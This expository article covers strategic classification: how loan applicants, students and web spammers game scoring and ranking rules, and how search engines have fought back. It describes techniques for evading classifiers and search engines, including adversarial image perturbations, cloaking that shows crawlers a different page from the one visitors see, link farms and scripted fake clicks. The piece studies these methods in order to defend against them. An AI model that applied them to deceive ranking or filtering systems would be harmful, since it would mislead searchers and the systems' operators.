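# How participants manipulate deployed scoring and ranking algorithms

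## Why people respond to scores

A scoring algorithm is a rule that turns measured facts about a person, a firm or a web page into a number. Banks use such numbers to decide who gets a loan, and universities use them to sort applicants. A ranking algorithm puts the things it scores in order, as a search engine does with web pages. Developers usually fit these rules to past records. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a bank trains a model on former clients' financial details and whether each client defaulted. The model then estimates each new customer's risk of default, and the bank grants the loan if the estimate is below a threshold.

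A score is deployed once somebody acts on it. The scorer designs and uses the scoring rule, and wants its results to be accurate. The participants are the people, firms or websites being scored, and they want a good result whether or not it is accurate. Features are the measured facts that the rule uses, and participants control many of them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) mentions borrowers who open additional credit accounts before they apply for a loan, and students who switch schools to stand higher in their class. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) points out that a page's traffic depends on its position in search results, because users look at and click only the top few. This gives website owners a strong motive to raise their pages' positions.

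*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual example of how a score can fail once people respond to it. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with how well a student does at school, so a model that an admissions office fits to old school records would give that number some weight. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can buy many books that nobody reads.

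Book counts did predict how well children would do before deployment, because families that value learning tend to own books and their children tend to do well. At that time, nobody had a reason to buy books to improve a child's chances of admission. After deployment, some families own books because they care about learning and others because they care about admission, and the book count no longer distinguishes between them. More old records would not help the admissions office, because they include no families who bought books to get in.

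### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same problem in monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, a longtime adviser at the Bank of England, held that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" when policy-makers use it to control something (restated in Goodhart 2006). McIntyre (2000) explains that this happens in finance because institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If a central bank tries to control one measure of money, business can move to assets that the measure leaves out. A teaching text from Lancaster University illustrates Goodhart's law with an example in which policy-makers restrict the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings, people who never marry also have children, and any link between rings and births disappears.

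The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern extended Goodhart's law beyond economics in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes her now-familiar version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hardt and colleagues conclude from the law that a classifier (a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as admit and reject) loses all its accuracy once the public can inspect it. This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's own, which includes the words "tend to". They also design classifiers that keep much of their accuracy when the public can inspect them, so they evidently do not think this loss is inevitable.

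Data can also shift after deployment without anybody trying to influence a score. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that predicts the fastest road out of a concert. If enough drivers follow the advice, the road jams and the prediction turns out wrong. Their bank has a similar problem if it charges higher interest to customers the model rates as risky, because the higher interest makes default more likely. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the modern theory back to that argument. Manipulation is the part of this wider problem in which participants act deliberately to get a better result for themselves.

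### Value minus cost

How much manipulation degrades a score depends on what participants stand to gain and how hard their features are to change. Researchers usually model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. In Podimata's version, the scorer announces a rule without knowing the features of the participant who will turn up. The participant compares the rule with their own features and decides what to change. The scorer then sees only the changed features. Hardt and colleagues call the two players Jury and Contestant, and Jury succeeds when the published rule gives Contestant the verdict that was right for the *original* features. Since Jury cannot change the rule after Contestant responds, it has to account for the response when choosing the rule.

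The manipulation cost is what a participant pays in money, effort or risk to change features. For a household that goes from 50 books to 100, it is the price of 50 books. Other features cost much more to change than they appear to. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and had to estimate what it costs a spammer to alter a message. Deleting a link takes no effort, but if the spammer wrote the message to spread a link to malware, deleting that link means losing the revenue it would have brought in.

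Write $x$ for the participant's original features, $\hat{x}$ for the features that the scorer gets to see, and $f$ for the deployed rule. The participant's utility, meaning the net benefit, is the value of the outcome minus the cost of the change:

$$u(x,\hat{x};f)=\mathrm{value}(\hat{x};f)-\mathrm{cost}(x,\hat{x})$$

The value term depends on the rule and on what the scorer sees. In some models every extra point of score has value, while in others the participant cares only about clearing a threshold. The cost term depends on where the participant starts and ends. The best response is the $\hat{x}$ that maximizes $u$. Staying put normally has zero cost, so a participant does so when the cost of every available change exceeds the value it would add. Well-qualified participants may also respond if they can see that the rule would otherwise reject them.

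The formula does not determine whether the participant has become better. Gaming means changing features without changing the quality that the scorer wants to measure, while improvement means changing features by changing the quality itself. Podimata gives the examples of a borrower who takes out more credit cards, which does not make the borrower more creditworthy, and a student who studies harder to pass an admission threshold, which does make the student a better candidate. Much of the theory leaves out improvement. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, note that classical models assume a response changes the features but not the true label, such as whether a borrower repays or defaults. In their variant, the true label depends on the features after the change, so a response can alter it.

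Gaming in this sense need not involve cheating. Hardt and colleagues use the word for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but still bring an unintended advantage. For example, buying books is legal, and a parent who owns 100 books and declares 100 is telling the truth.

### A lending example

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Applicants with a true score of 60 or above repay, and the others do not. A loan makes any applicant better off by 10, and each point applicants add to the score the bank sees makes them worse off by 1. The added points don't improve their ability to repay, so every change is gaming. Applicants who would be equally well off whether or not they changed their score change it.

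If applicants could not change anything, a threshold of 60 would let the bank lend to everyone who repays and to nobody else.

Now the bank publishes the threshold and the applicants respond. Someone at 70 already qualifies and does nothing. Someone at 55 needs five more points, pays 5 for them, receives a loan worth 10 and comes out 5 ahead. An applicant with a true score $x$ below 60 has to buy $60-x$ points, so the utility of moving is

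$$10-(60-x)=x-50$$

and this is zero or more for every $x$ from 50 up. The applicant at 50 pays 10 for a loan worth 10, breaks even, and moves by the rule for ties. The applicant at 49 would have to pay 11 and stays away. A published threshold of 60 therefore admits everyone from 50 up, including the whole band between 50 and 60 that will not repay.

Hardt and colleagues break ties the other way, by assuming that an indifferent Contestant stays put. When scores are spread evenly, this choice affects only an applicant at exactly 50, so it makes no substantive difference.

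The assumption that applicants know the threshold matters more. Most of the theory assumes that participants know the rule fully, but Podimata concedes that they seldom do. Instead of raising the threshold, the bank might keep it secret, and fear of gaming is a common argument for secrecy in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues doubt that a rule can stay secret, because information leaks, outsiders can often work out the rule by watching who gets accepted, and some regulators require disclosure. People also try to game a rule without knowing its exact formula. Castillo and Davison observe that web spammers do not know which features a search engine uses, and that their best strategy is to game any signal they believe it uses.

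### Permitted optimization and manipulation

In the lending example, who repays is given, so gaming is easy to identify. In practice, scorers and participants disagree about which changes are legitimate, and in web search they have done so since the industry's early days. Site owners hire search engine optimization specialists to rework pages so they rank higher in the unpaid results. Search engines allow some of this work and penalize the rest as web spam, meaning pages or links made to get a higher rank than the content merits.

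In 2001 Alan Perkins proposed a test, quoted by Castillo and Davison, for telling spam from legitimate work. He defined spam as any attempt to deceive a search engine's relevance algorithm. Legitimate work, by his test, is whatever a site owner would do even in a world without search engines, along with any practice that a search engine has permitted in writing. For example, a baker would put opening hours on a website even without search engines, but would then have little reason to repeat the word "bread" forty times in white letters on a white background.

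Google's *Webmaster Guidelines*, in a copy archived in February 2005, included this question for site owners: "Would I do this if search engines didn't exist?" Yet the same page recommended two steps that hardly anyone would take without search engines: viewing the site in a text-only browser, because most crawlers (the programs that fetch pages for a search engine) read a site much as such a browser does, and submitting the finished site to Google.

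Google later changed "Make pages for users" to "Make pages primarily for users". Cutts, one of the guidelines' main authors, explains in *Improved SEO documentation galore!* that some people had misread the old sentence as a ban on doing anything for search engines alone. He lists several acceptable practices that visitors never notice, such as sending Google a sitemap or writing a page description that browsers do not display.

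So the question about a world without search engines cannot be the whole test. Perkins's clause about written permission allows the sitemap, but only because the search engine has approved it. Under that clause, the scorer decides what counts as manipulation, and a site owner who thinks the decision is unfair has no independent standard to appeal to. The question can also count real improvement as manipulation. Podimata's student might never have studied without an admission threshold, but has still learned something. Similarly, a site owner who writes a fuller, clearer page only to rank higher has still improved the page.

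In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming as any action intended to raise a page's rank without improving the page's true value, which is close to the definition of gaming given above. By that definition, they say, most professional optimizers engage in spamming. Some of those optimizers define spam much more narrowly, as only pushing a page up for queries unrelated to its topic, and regard other ways of boosting a relevant page as ethical.

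Nobody can directly observe a page's "true value". Human judges disagree even on the simpler question of whether a page is spam. Castillo and Davison report agreement scores from two sets of assessments, 0.45, which they call poor, and 0.56, which they call moderate. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A site with good content can also deceive the search engine. In 2006 Google temporarily dropped the German sites of BMW and Ricoh from its index over deceptive redirects, although both sites held legitimate, high-quality material.

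Under its current spam policy, Google judges practices largely by their purpose. The policy covers attempts to deceive users or manipulate the search systems, and it now extends to the AI-generated answers in Google Search. A site may sell links as long as it labels them so that they carry no ranking credit. What Google penalizes can also depend on the searcher's location. Google objects when an outside company places pages on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's standing. Its staff may manually penalize such pages in results for users outside the European Economic Area. For users inside the area, Google imposes no such penalty but may rank the pages separately from the host site.

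## How self-interested responses differ from adversarial perturbations

Security researchers study adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a model err. In a well-known example, noise too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, point out that this shows what an attacker can do, but not why anyone would do it. Loan applicants, by contrast, have an obvious motive for changing their inputs, since they want the loan.

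The difference affects how a scorer should design a rule. Guarding against an opponent who wants every possible error reduces accuracy, and some of that loss is unnecessary if participants want only a few of those errors.

### The two objectives

Write $y$ for the true label of an input $x$, such as "repays" or "defaults", and $\ell(y,f(x))$ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the rule's verdict is. The adversary picks the change that maximizes the loss:

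$$\hat{x}_{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ \ell\big(y,f(x')\big)$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of inputs the adversary may choose from, usually everything within a fixed distance of the original. That distance is the perturbation radius. The participant's best response maximizes their own utility instead:

$$\hat{x}_{\mathrm{part}}=\arg\max_{x'}\ \big[\mathrm{value}(x';f)-\mathrm{cost}(x,x')\big]$$

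The true label appears in an adversary's objective function but not in a participant's. The adversary needs the label to steer the model away from it, while the participant only needs to know which prediction benefits them.

A scorer who faces an adversary has a minimax problem, which is to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is an equal loss for the other. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for a damaging perturbation of each training example and fits the model to the perturbed examples.

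In the lending example, suppose an adversary could move every applicant's score by up to 10 points in either direction. With the threshold at 60, the adversary would raise defaulters who score between 50 and 60 above it and push good borrowers who score between 60 and 70 below it, so the bank would misjudge 20% of all applicants. Real applicants have no reason to lower their own scores, so they cause only the first kind of error, which affects 10%.

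### Differences in practice

Qualified participants want the scorer to get the right answer. Hardt and colleagues argue that zero-sum models fit college admissions poorly, because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. Manipulation can even correct a scorer's mistake. If the bank raised its threshold to 70, an applicant who scored 65 and would repay could spend 5 to reach 70 and get a loan worth 10. An adversary would leave that applicant at 65, because the rejection is already an error.

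The applicant with a score of 65 still has to manipulate it to get a loan they deserved anyway. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) reports this side effect in its experiments, where rules that resist gaming wrongly rejected some people who might never have gamed. Those people had to either manipulate or accept the wrong decision.

Participants are also limited by costs, whereas an adversary is limited by a fixed radius, within which it can make any change at no cost. Image researchers often set this radius at 8/255, which lets an attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. In the lending example, the limit of 10 points depends on what the loan is worth. If it were worth 20, applicants would buy up to 20 points.

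Modelling costs is more realistic, but the scorer then has to know them. If a point costs applicants 0.5 instead of the 1 the bank assumes, defaulters with scores from 40 to 60 get loans, a band twice as wide as the bank expects. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) proved in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that, for a broad class of cost functions, even a small error in estimating costs can reduce a rule to trivial accuracy in the worst case.

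Adversarial noise normally affects one input at the moment the model reads it, and the attacker hopes nobody will notice. Participants tend to make lasting, visible changes. A borrower's new credit account stays open, a student attends the new school, and anybody can read a rewritten web page. Competitors can therefore copy the change, and the scorer can inspect it. The difference is one of degree, since somebody who tampers with a road sign to confuse self-driving cars also makes a lasting, visible change.

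A published rule also lets everyone respond at once, which can change the whole distribution of scores, whereas the adversary's formula treats each input separately. After the lending bank announces its threshold of 60, it sees no scores between 50 and 60, and a tenth of its applicants score exactly 60. Where places are limited, each participant's response also changes what the others have to do to get one.

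A participant's response may change the true label, as studying for a test can, whereas an image of a panda still shows a panda after an adversarial perturbation. According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), when responses change the true label, participants may be better off if the scorer anticipates those responses. Strategic classification has known mathematical links to adversarial learning, but *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists as an open question whether similar links exist when participants really improve.

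### Spam filters and the move away from zero-sum games

Much of the early work on this distinction concerned e-mail spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The payoffs are not zero-sum, although Hardt and colleagues list the paper among the early zero-sum models. The simulated spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 for each word added to disguise it, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. The filter loses at least 10 when it blocks a legitimate message, but the spammer gains nothing. Dalvi and colleagues also note that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

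Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. It missed 94 of the original spam messages, and all 481 once the simulated spammer had added innocent-looking words. The researchers then built a filter that identifies which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one received, and adds up their probabilities. This filter missed only 93 of the spam messages.

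It also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. A spammer who disguises messages rarely sends one that looks like obvious spam, so a message that does look like spam is more likely to be legitimate than before.

This near-complete recovery relied on a spammer who did exactly what the filter expected. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer did not know that the filter had adapted. The recovery was weaker when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. The ordinary filter then missed 408 messages, and the adapted one missed 164. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and they studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it.

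Other researchers did use true worst-case models. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) describe several in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. One minimizes the worst-case loss when each data point may lie anywhere in a box around its recorded position. In others, an adversary deletes features. Brückner and Scheffer object to these models because a fraudster's profit from stolen account details is not simply the reverse of an e-mail provider's goal, which is to catch spam without blocking legitimate mail.

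In their alternative, the provider commits to a filter and the senders respond according to their own loss function. One version sets the senders' loss at $\log(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the filter's spam score for a message. The loss rises with $z$ whether or not the message is spam, because every sender wants their message delivered. For simplicity, Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders, honest and abusive, as a single player.

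They trained this filter and several others on small samples of the oldest messages in four e-mail collections, then tested them on later mail. Counting only statistically significant differences, the filter that modelled senders as self-interested beat one based on a worst-case version of the same game 48 times and lost 9 times. The worst-case filter beat a standard classifier, which ignored the senders' responses, 50 times and lost 8 times. Assuming the worst of senders was therefore much better than ignoring their responses, and modelling their actual interests was better still. The gain was small on the one collection that covered only a few months, probably because senders had little time to change their behaviour.

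The model also predicts which senders will respond. At the lowest cost of change that Brückner and Scheffer report, senders in the model add or delete about 32 words in each spam message but only 3 in each legitimate one, although both kinds of message cost the same to change. Honest senders rarely need to change anything, because the filter would usually deliver their mail anyway.

### One model for both

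Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, put adversaries and self-interested participants into one model. They give each participant a number $r$ for how much that participant prefers the positive label to the negative one. In the notation used so far, the participant's utility is

$$r\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[f(\hat{x})=+1\big]-\mathrm{cost}(x,\hat{x})$$

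where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the rule gives the positive label and 0 otherwise. A participant with a negative $r$ wants the negative label. The set of values that $r$ may take determines what kind of problem the scorer has:

- With the set $\{0\}$, nobody cares about the outcome. Nobody pays to change anything, and the problem is ordinary machine learning.
- With $\{1\}$, everybody wants the positive label equally, as in the strategic classification of Hardt and colleagues.
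- With $\{-1,1\}$, some want the positive label and some the negative. This is the adversarial case if each participant also wants the opposite of their true label.

The costs determine the perturbation radius. A participant who values the preferred label at 1 will never make a change that costs more than 1, so the changes available to an adversary are those that cost at most 1.

Every applicant in the lending example has $r=10$. Setting $r=-10$ for those who would repay, and changing nothing else, would turn all the applicants into adversaries.

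Some populations fit neither extreme. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set simple rules for who should get a test. Sundaram and colleagues note that people who could work from home and had leave benefits tended to want a test, while some people on lower incomes without leave preferred to avoid one because they feared losing pay. These preferences depended on working conditions and not on who was infected.

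Such mixtures can be harder to handle than adversaries. Sundaram and colleagues studied how long it takes to compute a linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. They assumed that some linear rule classifies everyone correctly even after they respond. A fast algorithm can find one if a given change takes the same effort from any starting point and everyone in the negative class wants the positive label at least as much as anyone in the positive class does. Adversaries meet the condition on preferences, and so do loan applicants who all value a loan equally. With arbitrary preferences, the task is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

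### What a worst-case defence costs

Ehrenberg and colleagues measured what a developer loses by preparing for an adversary who never comes. They start from the observation that an opponent who gains from every error includes all opponents who gain from only some. Adversarial training therefore prepares for the worst of all possible opponents. If the developer can narrow these down to a smaller set $U$, the lowest achievable error rates fall in this order:

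$$\text{no opponent}\ \le\ \text{worst opponent in }U\ \le\ \text{adversary}$$

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. They trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, and let attackers change each colour value by up to 8/255. Ordinary training gave 93.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under adversarial attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.8%.

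They then tested the adversarially trained model against opponents with narrower aims. An opponent with one target per class might want the model to classify every dog as a cat and every ship as a truck, and gain nothing from other mistakes. The model's accuracy averaged 69.9% against such opponents and 58.5% against opponents with three targets per class. Among one-target opponents, accuracy ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, depending on the targets.

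The loss of 13.3 points on unaltered images is large by the standard of some later models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that exceeds 85% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 50% under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models and reported accuracies of 82–94% on unaltered images and 27–64% under attack. It still found a substantial loss of accuracy between models of the same architecture.

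Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried "strategic training", in which the developer perturbs training images only towards the classes the opponent wants. The table gives their results in percent for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the adversarially trained model's accuracy in brackets.

| Errors the opponent wants | Against that opponent | Unaltered images | Full adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known target per class | 76.6 (68.6) | 90.6 (79.8) | 30.2 (45.5) |
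| Any class of the other kind (animal to vehicle, or the reverse) | 73.4 (67.4) | 85.1 (79.8) | 33.4 (45.5) |
| Any class of the same kind | 52.5 (49.6) | 78.9 (79.8) | 40.7 (45.5) |
| Any class higher in a preference order | 61.0 (58.5) | 83.3 (81.7) | 37.6 (48.0) |

Knowing the opponent's aims helped the developer in every case tested, and it helped most when the developer knew the exact targets. It helped little against opponents who wanted errors within the same broad category, such as a dog labelled as a cat, because adversarial attacks mostly produce those errors anyway.

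The last row comes closest to the behavior of scored participants. Ehrenberg and colleagues compare it to an online seller who wants a photograph of a used item to earn a better condition grade. If the system has graded the item too low, the seller may even be correcting a mistake. The gain in that row was only 2.5 points. All these opponents were simulated and could make any change within the radius without expense or effort. The experiments therefore measured the effect of different aims, but not the effects of expense, effort, lasting changes or responses by many people at once.

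The last column shows the risk of misjudging the opponent's aims. A model trained for one known target per class falls to 30.2% accuracy when the opponent instead wants any error at all. An opponent who knows what the developer left undefended can do more damage. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained another network, VGG, only against confusions between animals and vehicles, then attacked it by making it confuse animals with other animals and vehicles with other vehicles. Its accuracy was 23.8%, against 46.4% for the adversarially trained model. They find it somewhat reassuring that the model kept some of its accuracy, but 23.8% is only about half of what adversarial training achieved.

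A developer can hedge against guessing the wrong opponent by randomly mixing others into the training. In experiments by Ehrenberg and colleagues, this raised accuracy against the worst wrongly guessed opponent, but even with the heaviest mixing, accuracy stayed below that of adversarial training. A developer can also use past attacks to guess an opponent's targets. The researchers recovered every target of their simulated opponents from attacks on an ordinary model. Attacks on an adversarially trained model often failed, and the model's classifications alone identified the intended target in only 54.2% of attacks by opponents with one target.

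### Three hard cases

Self-interested participants can still do harm. An e-mail spammer's true label, for example, is always "spam", so every success is an error by the filter. Unlike an adversary, the spammer wants only one kind of error, which is spam getting through, and gains nothing when the filter blocks a message from somebody's doctor. The spammer also has to keep the message persuasive while changing it to pass the filter.

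Suppose a firm buys spam links to a competitor's page, hoping that a search engine will penalize the page. The usual model of a participant does not cover this, because the firm is changing somebody else's features. If the competitor's page deserves its rank, the attack is adversarial, since the firm wants a good page to receive a bad score. But the firm has no wish to ruin the search engine. It will attack only the few pages that compete with its own, and only while the extra customers are worth more than the links cost. If the competitor's page reached its rank by cheating, the sabotage might even make the ranking more accurate.

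A coordinated political campaign is harder to classify. If it wants its candidate's pages to rank above the opponent's, it has a preference order like the online seller's, and the search engine can plan for that. But the value of a higher rank is hard to estimate, because the campaign's backers may spend far more than they could earn back. Brückner and Scheffer's spam model simplifies by treating many senders as one player, which is accurate here if one office directs all the accounts. If the campaign instead wants voters to distrust the search engine, any conspicuous error helps, and the minimax model fits. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two aims apart for a long time.

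### When worst-case modelling is the right choice

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, an earlier paper on spam filtering, Brückner and Scheffer call the minimax solution "overly pessimistic" for opponents who minimize their own costs, but recommend it for an opponent who wants to do as much harm as possible. It also suits a scorer who knows nothing about the opponent's goals, because it minimizes the worst-case loss. A rule designed for rational self-interest can do worse than the minimax rule against an opponent who will accept a loss to hurt the scorer. Someone trying to discredit a search engine could be such an opponent, but an ordinary loan applicant is not.

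Ehrenberg and colleagues likewise accept that adversarial training is safer than their own method for a given radius. This added safety matters most where a single bad error is intolerable, as when a car misreads a stop sign. But the guarantee covers only changes within the radius, and a participant who can make a larger change has no reason to stay inside it.

A scorer may also know what participants want but not what it costs them to change their scores. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld address this case with public policy in mind, since an agency may have only one chance to set a rule. They choose the rule that minimizes the largest loss over a set of plausible cost functions. A bank could use this approach if it did not know whether a point costs its applicants 0.5 or 1. It would prepare for both costs, but not for good borrowers who try to be turned down.

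## Search manipulation from keyword stuffing to paid links

Website owners have been changing their pages to suit search engines since the 1990s, so web search has the longest record of how participants respond to a ranking. Spirin and Han, in *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, date the concept of web spam to 1996. Search engines have since added many signals, the features they use to rank pages, and spammers have targeted one after another.

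### What a high rank is worth

Spirin and Han cite findings that people request only the first page of results for 85% of queries, and that they click only the first three to five links. A page ranked thirtieth gets very few visitors, however good it is.

Spammers earn very little per visitor. Amit Singhal, who worked on ranking at Google, estimated that typical spammers in 2005 expected to earn a few dollars per sale on Amazon or eBay, about $6 per sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 for each new member of a pornographic site. If one visitor in 10,000 bought Viagra, a million visitors would bring in about $600. Castillo and Davison, who report these estimates, conclude that a spammer needs millions of page views to stay profitable. But software can produce millions of pages at almost no cost, so spamming can be profitable even if search engines catch most of them.

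Advertisers on the same results page pay the search engine for every click and lose money on visitors who have no interest in their product, so they have reason to bid on words that describe what they sell. Site owners, however, pay nothing for visitors from the unpaid results, and a spammer gains from any visitor.

Search engines keep their formulas secret, but researchers have run controlled experiments to find out which factors affect rankings. Castillo and Davison note that spammers could repeat some of these experiments. Because spammers try to manipulate every signal they suspect affects rankings, old methods stay in use long after search engines have learned to detect them.

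### Keywords, hidden text and cloaking

The early search engines WebCrawler, AltaVista and Lycos ranked pages mainly by the words in their text and addresses. A standard formula of this kind, TF-IDF, gives page $p$ the following score for query $q$:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{TF}(t,p)\cdot\mathrm{IDF}(t)$$

The term frequency, TF, is the share of the page's words that match the query word $t$. The inverse document frequency, IDF, is higher for rarer words, so "sourdough" counts for more than "the". A single site owner has little influence over IDF, because it depends on the whole collection of pages, but has complete control over the TF of their own pages.

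Suppose a baker's page has 200 words, two of which are "bread", so the term frequency (TF) of "bread" is 0.01. If the baker adds the word forty more times in white letters on a white background, the TF becomes 42/240, or 0.175, and the page's score for the query "bread" is 17.5 times as high. Later formulas, such as BM25, give less credit for each additional repetition.

Repeating keywords helps a page rank for a few chosen queries. Spammers who wanted to match as many queries as possible filled their pages with unrelated words, or scattered keywords through articles copied from other sites. They also put extra keywords in meta tags, the descriptions in a page's code that visitors don't see. Search engines then gave meta tags little weight or ignored them, so honest descriptions also counted for little or nothing.

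Researchers also trained software to recognize the spam itself. Castillo and Davison count a 2006 study by Ntoulas and colleagues among the most comprehensive of its kind. It found that spam pages tended to have unusually many words in their titles and to be so repetitive that a compression program could shrink them a great deal. Their classifier caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages in a hand-labelled sample of 17,168 pages. It also flagged about 200 legitimate pages, roughly one in eleven of the pages it flagged.

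All these methods depend on the copy of the page that the search engine's crawler downloads. With cloaking, a site sends the crawler one page and human visitors another. The site's server recognizes a crawler by the name it gives or by its internet address. According to industry folklore, spammers trade lists of these addresses. A redirect could have the same effect because most crawlers did not run scripts. The crawler read the original page, while a script on that page sent the visitor's browser to a different one. Google dropped BMW's and Ricoh's German sites in 2006 for using such redirects, which showed that it would punish even a famous company whose site people were looking for.

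To detect cloaking, Wu and Davison proposed downloading each page twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser. If the copies differ substantially, the search engine downloads another pair, because many pages change between visits. It flags the page only if the two crawler copies match, the two browser copies match, and the crawler copies differ from the browser copies. Even two downloads per page are too many for a whole index, so a search engine can run this test only on a sample or on suspicious pages. Posing as a browser also goes against widely accepted rules for crawlers.

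A search engine sampling results to check for cloaking can focus on queries that bring in a lot of advertising revenue. Chellapilla and Chickering found much more cloaking among results for popular queries than for others, and it was most common for queries with high advertising revenue.

### Links, comments and clicks

Google's early advantage was PageRank, which scores a page by the links pointing to it and gives more weight to links from pages that score well. Site owners have less control over other people's links than over their own text, and Google's early publicity presented its rankings as hard to tamper with. Once Google became popular, spammers built link farms, groups of pages linked together to raise the rank of some of them. They also bought expired domain names to inherit the previous sites' reputations, and broke into respected sites to insert links.

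Eiron and colleagues (2004) computed PageRank for 100 million pages and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their position to link manipulation. All 11 were pornographic sites, according to Spirin and Han. Search engines combine PageRank with other signals, so searchers did not necessarily see these pages.

Search engines also treat a link's anchor text, the words a user clicks on, as a description of the linked page. In 2001 the blogger Adam Mathes asked readers to link to a friend's blog with the words "talentless hack". This was an early link bomb, or Google bomb, in which many people link to a page with the same words so that it ranks highly for them. The method suits obscure phrases because few other pages compete for them. During the 2004 US presidential election, several search engines returned George W. Bush's home page first for "miserable failure".

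Link bombs are harder to classify than link farms because the links come from many different people, some of whom mean what they write. In January 2007 Google changed its algorithm so that searches for the phrases used in these links usually returned discussions of the prank instead of its target.

Blogs, forums and wikis gave spammers another source of links, since strangers could post comments on respected sites for free. In 2005 Google, Yahoo, MSN Search and the major blogging services introduced nofollow, a label for links that search engines should give no ranking credit. Blog software could add it automatically to links from untrusted users. Nofollow did not end the problem. In April 2010 the filtering service Mollom reported that 90% of the comments it processed were spam, and Akismet, another filter, reported 83%, though sites that install a filter probably attract more spam than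 most.

One likely reason is that posting a comment takes almost no effort, so spammers gained little by checking whether a link would count. Castillo and Davison knew of no published study that measured whether nofollow deterred spammers or improved rankings. By 2009, 2.7% of all links carried the nofollow label, but almost three quarters of those led to other pages on the same site, which suggests that site owners were mostly using it to steer ranking credit towards the pages they wanted to promote.

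Spammers also ran their own blogs. Blogs send automatic notices, called "pings", when they have new content. Kolari and colleagues examined 15 million pings from November 2006 and found that about 75% came from spam blogs. Some spam blogs were easy to spot because they posted at exact intervals, such as every three hours, whereas people who post regularly are less precise.

Search engines then began to use clicks to rank results. If most people who search for a phrase choose the third result, it may deserve to be first. Spammers responded with scripts that submit a query and click on the spammers' pages, and they spread this activity over networks of infected computers to hide it. Zhang and Moffat examined a log of 15 million search-engine entries from 2006 and found that machines had produced about 90% of its hundred largest sessions. They did not try to separate malicious activity from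 harmless automation, so the figure is weak evidence of how much fake clicks changed rankings. Buehrer and colleagues could tell automated from normal sessions with over 90% accuracy, using clues such as how many queries arrived within ten seconds.

### Content farms and paid links

By about 2010, companies that critics called content farms were paying freelance writers small sums for huge numbers of short articles on whatever people searched for. The text was original and readers could see all of it, so tests for copied or hidden text did not catch it. To measure quality, Google asked human raters questions about websites, such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card details, and developed an algorithm that reflected their answers. Google released this change, known as Panda, in February 2011 and said that it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries.

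Paid links can be hard to tell from honest ones, because both the buyer and the seller may run real businesses. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the American retailer J. C. Penney had ranked at or near the top for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It had been helped by thousands of links, many on sites unrelated to those products. The company denied any involvement in placing them and dismissed its search consultants. Google manually demoted the site, which fell from 1st to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" within about two hours.

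J. C. Penney sold dresses and luggage, so many searchers probably found what they wanted. The links mostly harmed competitors that had not benefited from similar ones.

In April 2012 Google released Penguin, an algorithm that demoted sites for keyword stuffing and unnatural patterns of links. Google said that it affected about 3.1% of English queries enough that a regular user might notice, and about 5% of queries in Polish, where spam was more common. Because one demoted page can affect many searches, these percentages do not measure how much spam Google demoted.

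Penguin also gave firms reason to fear that competitors would sabotage them by buying spam links to their sites. In October 2012 Google introduced a tool that lets site owners disown links. In 2016 it changed Penguin to discount spam instead of demoting the whole site, so competitors had less to gain from sabotage.

### How common web spam is

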